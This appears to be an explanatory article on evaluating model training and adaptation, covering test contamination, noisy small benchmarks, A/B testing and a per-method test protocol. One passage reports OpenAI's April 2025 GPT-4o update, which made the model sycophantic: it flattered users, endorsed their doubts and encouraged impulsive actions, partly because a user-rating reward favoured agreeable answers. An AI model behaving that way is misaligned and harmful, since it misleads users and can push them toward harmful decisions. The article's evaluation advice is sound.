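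*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated long calculations, where correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not. But long calculations are quite different from competition mathematics, so prior exposure to the test questions may not be the only reason the results differed.

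*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and concludes that contamination can't be the whole explanation. It also argues that GRPO's safeguard provides no useful learning signal of its own. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) returns to memorisation as the explanation and traces the gains to particular layers of the model. The evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 is strong, but the cause of the gains in other models is unsettled.

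The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know whether training taught the model anything. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control. In the original experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only about 8 points depended on the rewards being informative. Developers can test other methods in a similar way, by comparing a long prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, or an adapter with one trained on shuffled answers.

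### Weak baselines and small tests

The starting score of 49.4% may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained model than other evaluations had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in a standardised test. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts and sampling settings might therefore have produced the same gains without training. But they compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen with better settings. A fair comparison would test the trained and untrained models under both sets of prompts and settings.

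The 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. The researchers ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests of different sizes, and the standard deviation between runs reached 5 to 15 points. Moving one model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

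They then retested published models in one standard setup. These are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
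| OpenThinker-7B | Supervised training | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill 1.5B that improved robustly across tests. Supervised training on the written reasoning of larger models gave bigger gains, which also persisted on the newer AIME questions.

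Reinforcement learning significantly improved models that had received no earlier instruction training, although usually by less than instruction training did. Repeating a 30-question test ten times reduces the noise from random sampling, but a developer who wants to know how a model handles other problems also needs more questions.

### What a test with real users adds

Offline tests contain only the questions someone thought to include, but real users ask other things, return the next day and act on the answers.

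An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of the model. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to attribute to chance can be attributed to the version. Assigning each user to one version is usually better than assigning each request separately, because a user's experience with a version can affect what they ask next. If the model keeps learning during use, each group also needs its own copy of the weights, so that updates from one group don't change the model the other group uses.

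Detecting a small effect requires many users. For example, to reliably detect a rise in accepted answers from 60% to 61%, with one answer per user, the operator would need about 38,000 users in each group.

An A/B test can also mislead if its measure of success is poor. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

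OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

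The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken another one that had limited sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on these ratings, so it could easily miss the same problem. Cursor's A/B test had the same weakness. A better test would add outcomes that the training doesn't reward, such as whether an independent expert finds the advice sound.

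OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. A developer should therefore test the exact combination of prompt, weights and software that users will receive. OpenAI reduced the harm on Sunday night by editing the system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old model that took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when A/B results are good.

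### A test protocol for each method

Before running any test, the developer should write down the measure of success, the number of items and the smallest gain that would justify the cost. The original and adapted models should then answer the same held-out questions on the same system, and someone should read the answers that changed. For changes that reach many users, a limited A/B test can follow. The other steps depend on the method:

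| Method | Benefit | Side effects | Cost | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Try several wordings and example orders against a well-written original prompt. Test the winner once on new items. | Test every other kind of request that will carry the prompt. | Count the added tokens per request and the calls spent searching for the prompt. | The model, the prompt or the software that assembles the context changes. |
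| Test-time training with a reset | Compare it with the same data in the prompt, and with equal computation spent on reasoning or extra attempts. Keep the scored answers out of training. | Test refusals and other skills before the reset. Afterwards, check that the original weights are back. | Measure the delay, memory and computation per case. | The base model, the training procedure or the kind of input changes. |
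| Accumulating updates | Run several long streams in different orders against a frozen model and one with periodic resets. | Repeat fixed tests of old tasks and conduct throughout the stream. | Include monitoring, stored checkpoints and rollbacks. | Test each version before release. If updates go live immediately, test on a fixed schedule and keep a version to return to. |
| PEFT | Use several training seeds and tune the learning rate. Compare the adapter with a well-tuned prompt that draws on the same examples. | Test unrelated tasks, prompts that resemble the training data, and answers with and without reasoning. | Include data, failed training runs and serving. | The base model, adapter, system prompt or reasoning setting changes, or users start asking for different things. |
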